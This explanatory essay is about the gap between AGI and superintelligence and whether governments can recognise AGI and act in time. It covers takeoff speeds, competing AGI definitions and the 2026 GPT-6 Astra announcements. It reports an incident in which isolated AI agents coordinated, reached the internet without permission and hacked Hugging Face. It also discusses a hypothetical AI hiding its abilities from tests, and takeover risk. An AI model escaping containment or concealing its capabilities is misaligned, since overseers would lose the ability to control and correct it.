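# Whether AGI will be recognised in time for governments to act: the period between AGI and superintelligence

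## AGI, superintelligence and the time between them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks, roughly the work a person can do with a computer. Superintelligence, also called artificial superintelligence (ASI), is AI far more capable than the best people, or than large human organisations, across almost all of those tasks. Many of the largest AI companies now treat AGI as a target for the next decade. Some researchers expect superintelligence to follow within months or a few years, and others expect a much longer gap. The length of this gap, or window, matters because governments need time to notice that they need a law, an inspection regime or an emergency power, and then to set it up. If the window is shorter than that, controls meant for the transition will come into force after it is over.

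Researchers dispute what should count as AGI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the policy research organisation RAND, describes a family of related concepts with no single threshold. It uses the term for systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report written mostly at Google DeepMind, defines AGI as a system at about the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. It adds that current models already outperform people at many tasks while falling short at others, so the first system to reach the median across this range will be superhuman at many of the tasks.

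Definitions of superintelligence also vary in whom the machine has to outperform. Genewein and colleagues require an ASI to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, and to do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. In an earlier essay, *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Nick Bostrom refused to count companies or the scientific community as superintelligences. He wrote that they are not intellects and that in many fields they perform much worse than one human brain, since nobody can, for example, hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. A machine could far surpass every individual scientist and still fall short of a whole research field, so the period between AGI and superintelligence may last considerably longer under Genewein and colleagues' definition than under one that only requires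 AI to surpass the best individuals.

### Takeoff

"Takeoff" is the usual word for the rise from about human-level AI to superintelligence. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* classifies takeoffs by how long they last. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. Societies can adapt during a slow takeoff. In a fast one, Bostrom writes, "Nobody need even notice anything unusual before the game is already lost," so only preparations already in place can help.

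Bostrom classifies takeoffs by clock time, which is the measure a government facing a deadline needs. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher whose 2018 definition Sarma and colleagues set beside Bostrom's, uses economic growth instead. He calls a takeoff slow if the economy doubles over four years before it first doubles over one year. A four-year doubling would still be extremely fast by historical standards, so a takeoff that Christiano calls slow can fit inside Bostrom's moderate class. The two measures can also give different results if capabilities grow inside a laboratory that has not yet released them, because economic output would not yet reflect them.

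People who expect a quick rise from AGI to superintelligence usually cite recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI systems build more capable successors, which then do the same. I. J. Good, who had been chief statistician in Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking team, made the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965; central passage reproduced on organism.earth). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better machine than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to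 tell them how to keep it under control.

Good's "unquestionably" is too strong, because a self-improvement loop can exist and still have little effect. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter on takeoff, gives the example of Google making its search engine 10 per cent faster. Google's own staff spend perhaps 0.5 per cent of their working hours on searches, so the company saves 0.05 per cent of its time and makes its next improvement only 1.0005 times as fast. Bostrom uses "crossover" for the point at which a system's further progress starts to come mainly from its own actions rather than from the work of others.

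Weak loops of this sort already exist. Genewein and colleagues list automated searches for better network designs, AI-assisted chip design and the everyday use of AI to write research code. They leave open whether the loop will strengthen or fade. Even an AI that does research without rest has to wait for experiments to finish. A system that improves itself also needs a reliable way to tell real improvements from apparent ones, and nobody yet knows how to do that fast enough.

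Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff likely and a slow one possible, because he expected the effort going into AI to grow faster than the difficulty of further gains. The guide lays out this argument step by step but finds it unconvincing, because growing interest in a project does not mean the project can rival the rest of the world in supplying what it needs. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* is blunter about a fast takeoff, and calls a jump from clearly subhuman to clearly superhuman AI in hours or days "simply absurd", because scientific and engineering projects do not run on such timescales. This objection carries weight against a takeoff of hours or days but much less against a moderate one, and a legislature would still struggle to respond to a takeoff of eight months.

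### Where the window starts

Good imagined a machine that surpasses people at everything, but his argument relies only on its ability to design machines. A system could write code and plan, run and interpret experiments well enough to take over most of AI research, yet still fail a broad definition of AGI because it was poor at, say, teaching or legal work. Progress might then speed up before anyone could reasonably announce AGI under that definition. Genewein and colleagues allow for a milder version of this when they note that systems less capable than AGI may help to accelerate the research that leads to it. The window can therefore open before AGI arrives, and an official who waits for AGI may miss part of it.

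The time governments have to act depends on the starting point. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* summarises a 2023 model by the researcher Tom Davidson, who predicted about three years from AI that can do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them, with significantly superhuman AI within a year after that. The forecast is old, but it shows how much the starting point matters. The same forecast gives a window of at most a year from when AI can do every job, or up to about four years from the 20 per cent mark.

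Acting on earlier signs would give governments more time, but those signs are harder to read and fewer people can see them. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages: when a capability first exists, most likely inside the company that developed it; when it is used in widely available products; and when it has measurable effects on jobs or national security. Self-improvement could begin and end at the first stage, while outsiders were still watching for the second or third. On takeoff, they therefore ask both how quickly capabilities will improve past human level and whether the improvement will be "observable in time to respond". They also cite exercises from 2024 in which participants' policy recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much lead time they thought they had.

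### The timing condition

Two delays stand between a new capability and a working control. The recognition delay is the time from the capability's existence to the point where governments know of it and accept that it is real. The response delay is the time they then need to decide on a control and make it effective. A control works in time only if

recognition delay + response delay < window,

with the recognition delay and the window counted from the same starting point.

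Suppose, for illustration, that superintelligence arrives 12 months after AGI. Governments take 6 months to recognise that AGI exists, 9 months to decide how to respond and 12 months to implement the decision. These delays add up to 27 months, so the control takes effect 15 months after superintelligence arrives. For the control to take effect by the time superintelligence arrives, the process would have to begin at least 15 months before AGI.

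A sequence that begins before AGI needs an earlier sign to trigger it, and the example allows officials 6 months to notice that sign and accept it as reason enough to act. If they acted on a forecast instead, they would need 21 months and could start 9 months before AGI. But counting back from AGI is of little use to officials who do not know when it will come, so the choice of an earlier sign matters a great deal. With the same invented delays applied to Davidson's figures, a government that waits until AI can do every job finishes at least 15 months late. One that starts at the 20 per cent mark could finish with as much as 21 months to spare, if it is willing to act on such a partial sign.

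Preparation shortens the sequence from the other end. The table keeps the invented delays and removes some of them.

| What governments have done before AGI | Delay that remains | 12-month window | 5-year window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27 months | 15 months late | 33 months to spare |
| Taken the decision | 18 months | 6 months late | 42 months to spare |
| Built the control, but not decided to use it | 15 months | 3 months late | 45 months to spare |
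| Taken the decision and built the control | 6 months | 6 months to spare | 54 months to spare |

In the 12-month column, shortening any one step would not bring the control in on time. Even with instant recognition, it would come in 9 months late if the other two steps were unchanged.

The condition is too lenient in one respect and too strict in another. It counts a control as timely if it takes effect the day before superintelligence, although a system well short of that could already do serious harm. It also assumes that each step starts only after the previous one finishes, whereas officials can draft a law while experts are still arguing about whether they need one. If a government can quickly impose a stopgap that slows development, the later steps also have more time. The delays are guesses about institutions, which sometimes move much faster in an emergency than in an ordinary year.

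With the same delays and a window of five years, governments could wait for AGI, take the full 27 months and finish 33 months before superintelligence. The dispute over whether AGI had arrived could last more than three years, instead of six months, without making the control late. If a first attempt failed after 27 months, a second could take just as long and still finish six months before superintelligence. Windows of one year and five years both belong to Bostrom's moderate class, but on these invented delays governments would have to act before AGI if the window were shorter than 27 months. Knowing that takeoff will be "moderate" is therefore little help in deciding whether to wait.

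## The argument for putting controls in place before AGI is declared

Nobody knows whether the window will last one year or five, so governments have to decide how much to prepare before they can tell which case they are in. Some researchers conclude that controls should be ready before anyone declares AGI. Different people have built up the case for this over about a decade, and it has four premises:

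1. No agreed event marks the arrival of AGI.
2. The most capable systems exist inside companies before outsiders see them.
3. The window may be shorter than the time governments need to respond.
4. Some controls lose their force once far more capable systems exist.

The conclusion is that governments should build controls beforehand and tie their use to signs that appear earlier than AGI.

### No fire alarm

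*There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, makes the best-known argument that no event will settle the matter. It starts from a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Latané and Darley had students complete a questionnaire in a room that began to fill with smoke. Five of the eight groups of three did not report the smoke, even when it made them cough. Students who were alone responded 75 per cent of the time, while those sitting with two actors who feigned apathy responded only 10 per cent of the time.

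Yudkowsky thinks people hold back in such cases because they fear looking foolish. Smoke under a door is a better sign of fire than a ringing alarm, but when the alarm rings everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so it becomes acceptable to leave. He argues that AI will produce warning signs but nothing that, like an alarm, makes it acceptable to act on them. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, researchers learned something about AI, and also that chess was easier than they had thought. Sceptics could say that Go was easier than expected too, after DeepMind's program AlphaGo mastered it, and they could give the same reply to any sign short of AGI.

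In the essay, Yudkowsky gave the example of an AI that seems smart in conversation, which he treated as already being AGI. A reader later asked in the comments whether ChatGPT therefore counted, since it did seem smart in conversation. People still disagree about whether it does, which tends to support his main point.

Experts do not provide the missing warning either. Yudkowsky once asked a conference panel, most of whom had agreed that AGI was very far off, to name the least impressive feat they were very confident AI could not achieve within two years. After a silence, two of them answered, and one named scores of 80 or 90 per cent on Winograd schemas, which test whether a machine can work out what a pronoun refers to. Scores were then 50 to 60 per cent, and within about six weeks a paper reported scores of up to 70 per cent.

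Yudkowsky also cites a survey of 352 AI researchers. One group gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every occupation within 121 years, while another group, asked about every task instead, said 44 years. He attributes the difference to guesswork and social pressure. A commenter suggested that the first group had just estimated dates for a series of increasingly difficult occupations, and may have felt they had to give a later date for the final question. Under either explanation, a government could hardly base its timetable on such answers.

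The essay was about when researchers should start work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), not about legislation. Fear of looking foolish explains why a room of students stayed silent better than it would explain why a regulator failed to act on a particular measurement despite a legal duty to do so.

### Systems that outsiders have not seen

A clear sign of AGI would not help people who could not see it. Yudkowsky points out that a breakthrough depends on what the best-informed people in a field know, while most forecasts come from people who know much less. Even insiders can misjudge how close a breakthrough is. In 1901, two years before the Wright brothers flew, Wilbur told Orville that powered flight was fifty years away. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90 per cent confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw one.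 Most of the world learned about atomic weapons from news of the bombing of Hiroshima. Yudkowsky picked these cases with hindsight, so they show that such surprises happen but not how often.

In AI, the gap between insiders and outsiders depends partly on when companies release their models. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, point out that companies use the relevant systems internally first, so much of AI research could become automated without anyone outside noticing. Field (2026), in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers, and 17 of them expected companies or governments increasingly to keep systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. The sample is small, and the finding is a forecast. Companies also earn money by releasing models,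 which gives them a reason not to keep them internal.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that outside knowledge of the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". Anthropic, for example, has published figures on how much of its research AI carries out. Because these releases are voluntary, a company can stop them when the figures matter most.

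Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published an essay in July 2026 called *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. According to Nairametrics, a Nigerian business news site, he expects AGI within the next few years and considers the period before it critical for laying technical, legal and ethical foundations. He wants the United States to set up a standards body to test the most advanced models before wide deployment, with submissions voluntary at first and mandatory later. Hassabis therefore agrees that governments should build the institution before AGI. But a test before wide deployment can still come after a company has started using the model for its own research, and AI progress could begin to accelerate at that point.

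### How confident the 22 authors are

Chan and colleagues have made the fullest recent case that governments may have too little time. Their paper has 22 authors, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Alan Chan, the first author, works at GovAI, which researches AI governance. Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, reported that Chan and colleagues wrote in a personal capacity.

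The paper's most confident claim is that AI systems are on track to do most AI research and development within a few years, and possibly all of it. The paper expresses much less confidence that this would set off an intelligence explosion, in which years of progress take months or less. It describes the evidence for one as preliminary, sometimes mixed and in places indirect, and says productivity gains so far have not reached the level needed to trigger one.

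Their main calculation uses a number they call the returns to research effort. If it is above 1, each improvement in AI speeds up the next, and if it is below 1, progress fades. The central estimates for three areas of AI research run from 1.2 to 1.9. If AI did all the research, the number stayed in that range and nothing else got in the way, progress would be ten times as fast within about 17 months, so a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. But for two of the three areas, the 90 per cent range around the estimate extends below 1. They also found mixed evidence on whether a shortage of computing power would hold progress back, and no direct evidence on how much long training runs would.

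With the invented delays from the previous section, a government that started on the day of full automation would need 27 months to put a control into effect. The control would arrive about ten months after the tenfold acceleration. This is only one scenario and is not meant as a forecast.

Some accounts of the paper are less cautious than the paper. The paper refers to "highly capable or superhuman" systems, which might be superhuman in only some fields, but GovAI's summary says that superintelligent systems might arrive rapidly. The paper also says that self-improving models "could" create an intelligence explosion. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers, executives warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, first reported its authors as saying that such models "will create" one, then added that the authors consider an explosion far from certain.

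Chan and colleagues state their policy advice more firmly than their forecast. They want governments to act urgently to see what happens inside the companies, develop ways to steer and constrain an intelligence explosion, and prepare society for its effects. They argue that an explosion would outpace normal policymaking, so governments must prepare in advance and activate those preparations as evidence comes in. They warn that "once an intelligence explosion begins, the window for action may close."

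The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, reached a similar position when it examined an open letter from employees of leading AI companies. The letter called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. IFP found evidence of rapid progress towards full automation, but much less understanding of how far this would speed AI up or how dangerous that would be. It still judged some preparation worthwhile. *The closing window for AI governance*, from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, contrasts regulation that takes years with the rapid change in all of the centre's scenarios. Because the centre wrote these scenarios itself, they illustrate the worry but don't test it.

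### Controls that stop working

Chan and colleagues give several reasons why a control introduced late might work less well than an early one. Checks between states, companies and branches of government hold only while none of them can vastly out-think and out-execute the others. Human oversight may weaken more gradually, as people do less of the research and lose the chance, and eventually the skill, to spot faults. A system with goals its developers did not intend could also corrupt the successors it helps to build.

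The paper cites a July 2026 incident to show that containment can fail. OpenAI had set roughly 1,200 AI agents to work on cybersecurity tests, each supposedly isolated from the rest. They coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The isolation failed even though the agents were well short of superintelligence, but the incident does not show that better isolation, built with that failure in mind, would fail too.

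Other controls may still work after superintelligence. A duty to publish test results or compensate victims, for example, could work much as before, provided that the systems and the people who run them still obey the law. The argument for acting early requires only that some important controls would stop working.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that governments cannot always leave the hard problems to superintelligence, even if it is aligned and better than any legislature at designing controls. Some challenges arise before its help is available, and some opportunities to deal with them close early. For example, states might sign a treaty to share the benefits and power of AI while none of them knows who will lead, but a state that is already ahead has much less reason to sign. This argument is compatible with leaving some problems until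 later.

The physicist Anthony Aguirre goes further and wants governments to close the "gates" to AGI and superintelligence. He worries most about systems that combine autonomy, generality and intelligence at or above the level of the most capable people, because they could replace people wholesale. If nobody can count on controlling such systems once they are built, the reliable safeguard is not to build them. This strengthens the case for acting early but also makes early action a much greater sacrifice, since the world would give up or postpone whatever good those systems could do.

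### What the conclusion depends on

If everyone agreed on the day AGI arrived, and officials could see inside every laboratory, there would be no delay in recognising it, but governments would still take time to respond. The case for preparing early therefore does not depend on the signal being unclear or companies being secretive. It fails if the period between AGI and superintelligence is certain to be long. If late controls are as good as early ones, the only reason to act early is to prevent harm in the meantime.

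Unclear signals and hidden systems also matter for deciding what should trigger the controls. A government could wait for a sign of AGI if that sign were public and undisputed and officials could switch on the controls within days. If people dispute the sign, or only insiders see it, the government needs an earlier trigger.

The conclusion also depends on two assumptions that are not among the four premises. The first is that someone can design a control that will work on systems that do not exist yet. The second is that there is an earlier sign worth acting on. Yudkowsky's essay supports the case for early controls but makes the second assumption harder to defend, because if every sign short of AGI is arguable, so is every sign a government might choose as a trigger. Chan and colleagues face the same problem when they ask for reporting that would detect the onset of an intelligence explosion,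 because they admit that defining one precisely is tricky and leave it for future work.

In his essay on fire alarms, Yudkowsky argues that people leave the building because they have agreed in advance what the alarm means, even though it is weak evidence of fire. One commenter suggested that people might learn to respond to a somewhat arbitrary AI milestone the way schoolchildren learn to respond to fire alarms, through drills. A legislature could create such an alarm by writing the milestone into law. Yudkowsky cannot remember ever leaving a building for an alarm and finding a real fire, but he lost only a few minutes each time. A company that halts its main research programme for a false alarm, however, loses far more, so it will contest any measurement showing that the milestone has been reached.

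The argument claims only that the window *may* be too short, so it also depends on what preparation costs. As a rough test, preparing is worthwhile if

p × L > C,

where p is the probability that the window is shorter than the delays, L is the harm that a ready control would prevent in that case, and C is the cost of preparing, including the cost of rules that turn out badly. If p is 10 per cent, the harm prevented has to be more than ten times the cost. A reporting duty could pass this test even if p were small. A ban on AGI needs a much higher p, or a very large L. The test leaves out any benefit that preparation brings if the window turns out to be long, and nobody can measure L. It does explain how people who disagree about an intelligence explosion can still support the same modest steps.

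### Rules written in ignorance

David Collingridge described the main difficulty with early rules in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, governments can change its course fairly easily but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they can see the harm, firms and habits have grown up around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. The International AI Safety Report, a scientific review that Bengio chairs, describes a similar "evidence dilemma" for AI. Measures introduced early, on limited evidence, may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but if governments wait for strong evidence, society may be unprepared or it may be too late to prevent the harm.

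The usual reply is that a government can build a control now without using it yet. It can write the law, train the inspectors and choose the measured sign that would trigger the control, then leave the control idle unless that sign appears. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, calls a plan bad if it needs more time than a 2027 arrival of superintelligence may allow, and equally bad if it fails because superintelligence does not arrive that year. A control prepared in this way can pass both tests.

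This does not fully resolve Collingridge's dilemma, because officials still have to choose which sign to watch for and design the control while they know too little. They may choose the wrong sign, and a badly designed power is open to abuse. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could use such a power to slow every company except its favourite. Early rules also become hard to remove, because agencies and established firms adapt to them and then defend them.

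Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct, which favours starting with controls that help regulators learn about AI. The researchers Field interviewed were divided over regulatory "red lines", but almost all of them favoured measures based on transparency. If a reporting rule requires the wrong figures, a regulator can amend it the following year. Acting too late is a worse mistake than acting too early, because an irreversible loss of control over AI could not be corrected. This reasoning is much weaker for early measures that are hard to undo.

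### Warnings from gradual progress

Paul Christiano, who defines a slow takeoff by economic growth, has long expected AI to improve gradually. He argued in 2018 that before there is an AI that transforms the world, there should be slightly weaker ones that already change it a great deal. If he is right, governments will receive warnings and can respond to those, rather than committing to anything based on speculation.

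Gradual progress strengthens the case for early triggers because it provides earlier warning signs. But a warning is useful only if enough time follows it, and Christiano, a leading proponent of gradual takeoff, now thinks there may be very little. In the Hinton Lectures, published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he sees a high risk of an AI takeover within three years and a meaningful risk within six to twelve months. On those estimates, the time left may be shorter than most laws take to pass. He says recent events are roughly what one might expect to see shortly before something very bad, and he thinks developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security and governance to stop later when it matters most. He acknowledges that he has no quantitative model behind these judgements.

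Progress that is smooth inside a laboratory may also look sudden from outside. The blog Astral Codex Ten illustrates this with an imaginary AI that wants to destroy humanity and whose IQ doubles every six months. Its IQ is now 200 and it would need 800 to build a decisive weapon, so its best plan is to hide its abilities for a year. Outsiders would see disappointing economic growth and then a sudden jump. The example requires an AI with hostile aims that can fool every test its developers run, and IQ is a poor measure of what a machine can do. A company that keeps its best models to itself could surprise the public in the same way, even if the AI deceived no one.

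### Slow adoption and resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that a jump in capability would change the world so quickly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between the invention of a method, its use in products, and its spread through the economy. The spread can take decades because organisations have to change how they work before they benefit from a new technology, and they move cautiously where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want governments to invest in resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm whatever its source. They are wary of drastic attempts to stop particular systems from existing, because these can concentrate AI in a few hands and make any failure there more serious.

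Much of this is persuasive for hospitals, courts and banks, but less so for AI companies. Chan and colleagues point out that a company can use an improved system in its own research almost immediately, that the work is mostly digital and has many clear measures of success, and that automating it brings a large competitive advantage. Research could therefore accelerate inside a few companies before the rest of the economy adopts the technology. Narayanan and Kapoor have a stronger point about what would happen next. Chan and colleagues accept that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains and regulatory approval would still take time.

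Resilience also takes time to build. Chan and colleagues give the example of biology, where AI could help design both viruses and vaccines. A virus spreads by itself, but people have to make, distribute and administer a vaccine. A government that wants better medical defences against AI-assisted attacks has to start before the attacks are possible. Narayanan and Kapoor's view is therefore an argument about which preparations to make, and it is a much better argument against banning AGI than against strengthening public health systems or getting better information about what AI companies are doing.

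### Waiting until AGI is deployed

Leicht, in *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy*, agrees that the period between AGI and superintelligence will be decisive but draws nearly the opposite conclusion about timing. He expects the period to last years, because companies will need time to deploy AGI, build computing capacity and find new technical methods. He argues that until human-level systems are in wide use, AI will not matter enough to voters to make proposals on the necessary scale politically viable, and nobody will know enough about the technology to design them well. In his view, earlier attempts to write specific policies for superintelligence have mostly proved inapplicable and have often been misunderstood.

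He would rather protect governments' ability to make good decisions when the time comes. AGI could put large numbers of office workers out of work, alarm countries without access to it and leave legislators unable to keep up. Any of these could lead to rushed, angry policy. So he recommends work now on the labour market, on wider international access to AI and on officials' understanding of the technology.

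Leicht says that most of his argument does not apply if a rapid intelligence explosion occurs. If five years pass between AGI and superintelligence, his advice may well be better than a detailed law written today, since its drafters would be guessing about systems they had never seen. If only one year passes, the public attention he is waiting for would come too late to be of much use. He acknowledges part of this danger, warning that even a shock that persuades legislators to act might come too late for states to build the capacity to do so. His claim about politics is harder to answer than his claim about timing. The employees' letter on pacing AI research shows that people can make ambitious proposals before AGI, but if legislatures will not pass them until AGI has disrupted voters' lives, early controls will not be built, however sound the argument for them.

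## Competing definitions of AGI and who gets to declare it

Leicht wants legislatures to wait until AGI is in wide use, while his opponents want controls ready before it exists. Both plans need someone who can tell whether AGI has arrived. In September 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he believed it had, and the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia agreed, but many researchers did not. Neither executive named a definition. Depending on which of the definitions then in use was applied, AGI had arrived several years earlier, had only just arrived or was still years away.

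### What would count as proof

In the 1990s, AGI was the goal of a small group of researchers who wanted to build general thinking machines, an idea their colleagues thought was crazy. Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* describes how the term's meaning has changed since then. People now often use "general" to mean "superhuman", although a pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic without being general. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice-president at Google, argues that the first large language models were general even though they were barely articulate. In 2023 he and the computer scientist Peter Norvig announced that AGI was already here, because these models could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. If breadth is the only criterion, AGI arrived before most governments had begun to discuss it.

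OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". To prove that a system meets this definition, someone would have to list the work people are paid for, weight it by value, and show that the system does more than half of it better than people do, with little supervision. The charter doesn't say whether physical work counts. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation researcher at the University of Sydney, points out that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what societies choose to reward. A change in wages could therefore move an unchanged system across the threshold.

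OpenAI has also described AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". Johnson asks which humans, at what, and with which tools. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, gives the wording of OpenAI's charter as "all economically valuable work" instead of "most", which sets a far higher bar.

Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI*, a 2023 paper by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues, uses a grid instead of a single threshold. One axis is performance and the other is generality, with a general system able to do a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. An "Emerging" system performs about as well as an unskilled person, or slightly better. A "Competent" one matches at least the median skilled adult, an "Expert" one the top 10 per cent and a "Virtuoso" the top 1 per cent. A "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. Morris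 and colleagues put the ChatGPT of 2023 at the Emerging level.

A system earns a general rating, such as Competent, by reaching that level on most cognitive tasks, so a system rated Competent overall can still be superhuman at chess. But Morris and colleagues left open which tasks count and what share of them a system must perform at that level. Competent is also a higher bar than Genewein and colleagues' median person, because it compares systems with skilled adults, and the median person cannot write software or translate Japanese at all.

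The most exact attempt to define AGI is *A Definition of AGI*, which Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and a large group of co-authors published in October 2025. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It lists ten abilities, taken from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the model of human intelligence behind many IQ tests. They are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed.

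"A Definition of AGI", by Dan Hendrycks and others, scores AI models on ten abilities worth ten points each. It divides each ability into narrower skills and tests them separately. A model that scores 100 matches an educated adult in all ten abilities. GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, scored 57, up from 27 for GPT-4. GPT-5 earned full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, 9 points for general knowledge, 7 for reasoning and none for storing long-term memories.

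Each ability is capped at ten points, so a model gains nothing from being better at mathematics than any human. The total can still mislead, because a system with full marks in nine abilities and none in memory storage would score 90, yet the paper compares such a system to a person with amnesia. Hendrycks et al. also give no credit for workarounds, such as using a very long working memory in place of the ability to learn.

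Hassabis, at Google DeepMind, sets the strictest of these tests. In his July essay, quoted by NDTV, he defines AGI as "a system that exhibits all the cognitive capabilities the brain has". Bauschard (2026) adds in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* that Hassabis expects those capabilities to be reasonably consistent, so a system that excels in one setting but is helpless in another would not qualify. Hassabis has also suggested testing a system's ability to invent by training it only on what people knew in 1910 and seeing whether it comes up with general relativity.

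François Chollet and ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI tests, care more about how efficiently a system learns a new skill. Joscha Bach, one of the AGI pioneers Musser interviewed, similarly thinks a truly intelligent system should not have to train on the whole internet first. A model could do most paid work and still fall short of this standard if it needed a vast amount of training for each job.

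The choice of definition matters more because AI improves unevenly, so a system can meet some definitions well before others. Suppose there are a hundred equally important cognitive tasks, and a system beats nine in ten skilled adults at 60 of them, matches the median skilled adult at 15 and fails badly at the other 25. If the tasks represent paid work, the system passes the charter's test. On the DeepMind grid, it is Expert if "most" means more than half, but not even Competent if "most" means nine tenths. It would lose roughly a quarter of the points in a Hendrycks-style score, and it fails Hassabis's definition.

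If its developers then fix the 25 failures at a rate of five a year, the system will meet Hassabis's definition five years after it met the charter's. If programming and running experiments are among the 60 tasks it was already good at, the window could open at the start of those five years, when people who hold the stricter definition would still be right to say that AGI does not exist.

### How far the definition moves the date

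The widest spread, 69 years, comes from a single 2023 survey in which Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers when machines would outperform people at every task and when full automation of labour would be possible. Sarma and colleagues report median answers of 2047 and 2116. They say the second date is later because full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability, but the survey told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption" for both questions.

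Occupations are made of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people could presumably do every occupation too. Much of the gap therefore seems to come from how Grace and colleagues asked the question, as it did in the older survey that Yudkowsky cites. Sarma and colleagues note that framing can shift estimates by 10 to 15 years even under the same definition. The answers also change over time. In the previous year's survey, researchers had said 2060 and 2164, so the first date moved 13 years earlier and the second 48 years earlier.

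Metaculus, a forecasting website, defines AGI with checklists. For "weakly general AI", a single system has to pass a conversation test, score at least 90 per cent on Winograd schemas, do well on the mathematics section of an American college entrance exam, and explore the first level of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The criteria for the "first general AI system" are harder to meet. The system has to pass a two-hour conversation test with judges who are trying to expose it as a machine, assemble a model car from instructions, and score highly on a broad set of exam questions and on programming problems.

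Sarma and colleagues report that forecasts on these questions have shortened from about fifty years to about five, counted from 2025. In July 2026, before the launch of GPT-6 Astra, Metaculus listed forecast dates of August 2028 for the weaker milestone and October 2032 for the stronger one.

| What has to exist | Who gives the date | Date |
|---|---|---|
| A model that can take on open-ended tasks | Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | By 2023 |
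| No test named | Brockman | About September 2026 |
| The weaker Metaculus checklist | Metaculus forecasters, July 2026 | August 2028 |
| All the brain's cognitive capabilities | Hassabis, June 2026 | About 2029 to 2030 |
| The stronger Metaculus checklist, with a robotics task | Metaculus forecasters, July 2026 | October 2032 |
| Machines better than people at every task | Researchers surveyed in 2023 | 2047 |
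| Machines able to do every occupation | Researchers surveyed in 2023 | 2116 |

Differences in definition don't explain all of this variation. The researchers in the last two rows are different people from the forecasters and answered three years earlier. Sarma and colleagues also found that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions even when they agree on a definition. The two Metaculus dates, a little over four years apart, make a fairer comparison because they come from the same site at the same time. With the invented delays from the first section, a government that started building a control at the first milestone could finish in 27 months, well before the second, while one that waited for the second would have nothing ready by then.

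### The declarations of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026) reports that Brockman said he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. He suggested people might one day see the model's release as the moment AGI arrived, and ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." Forlini reports that he also said AGI had come in bits and pieces, rather than in one moment as he had originally predicted. That fits Yudkowsky's argument that no single event would settle the matter.

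Reports conflict over whether OpenAI itself claimed to have built AGI. Fast Company Middle East's *OpenAI unleashes Astra, its most capable and controversial model yet* says it did. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) says Brockman told reporters that Astra "qualifies", but quotes him leaving that judgement to the reader. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Claims We're in the AGI Era With Release of GPT-6 Astra* describes the company as "not quite declaring AGI", and Bauschard writes that OpenAI made no official declaration.

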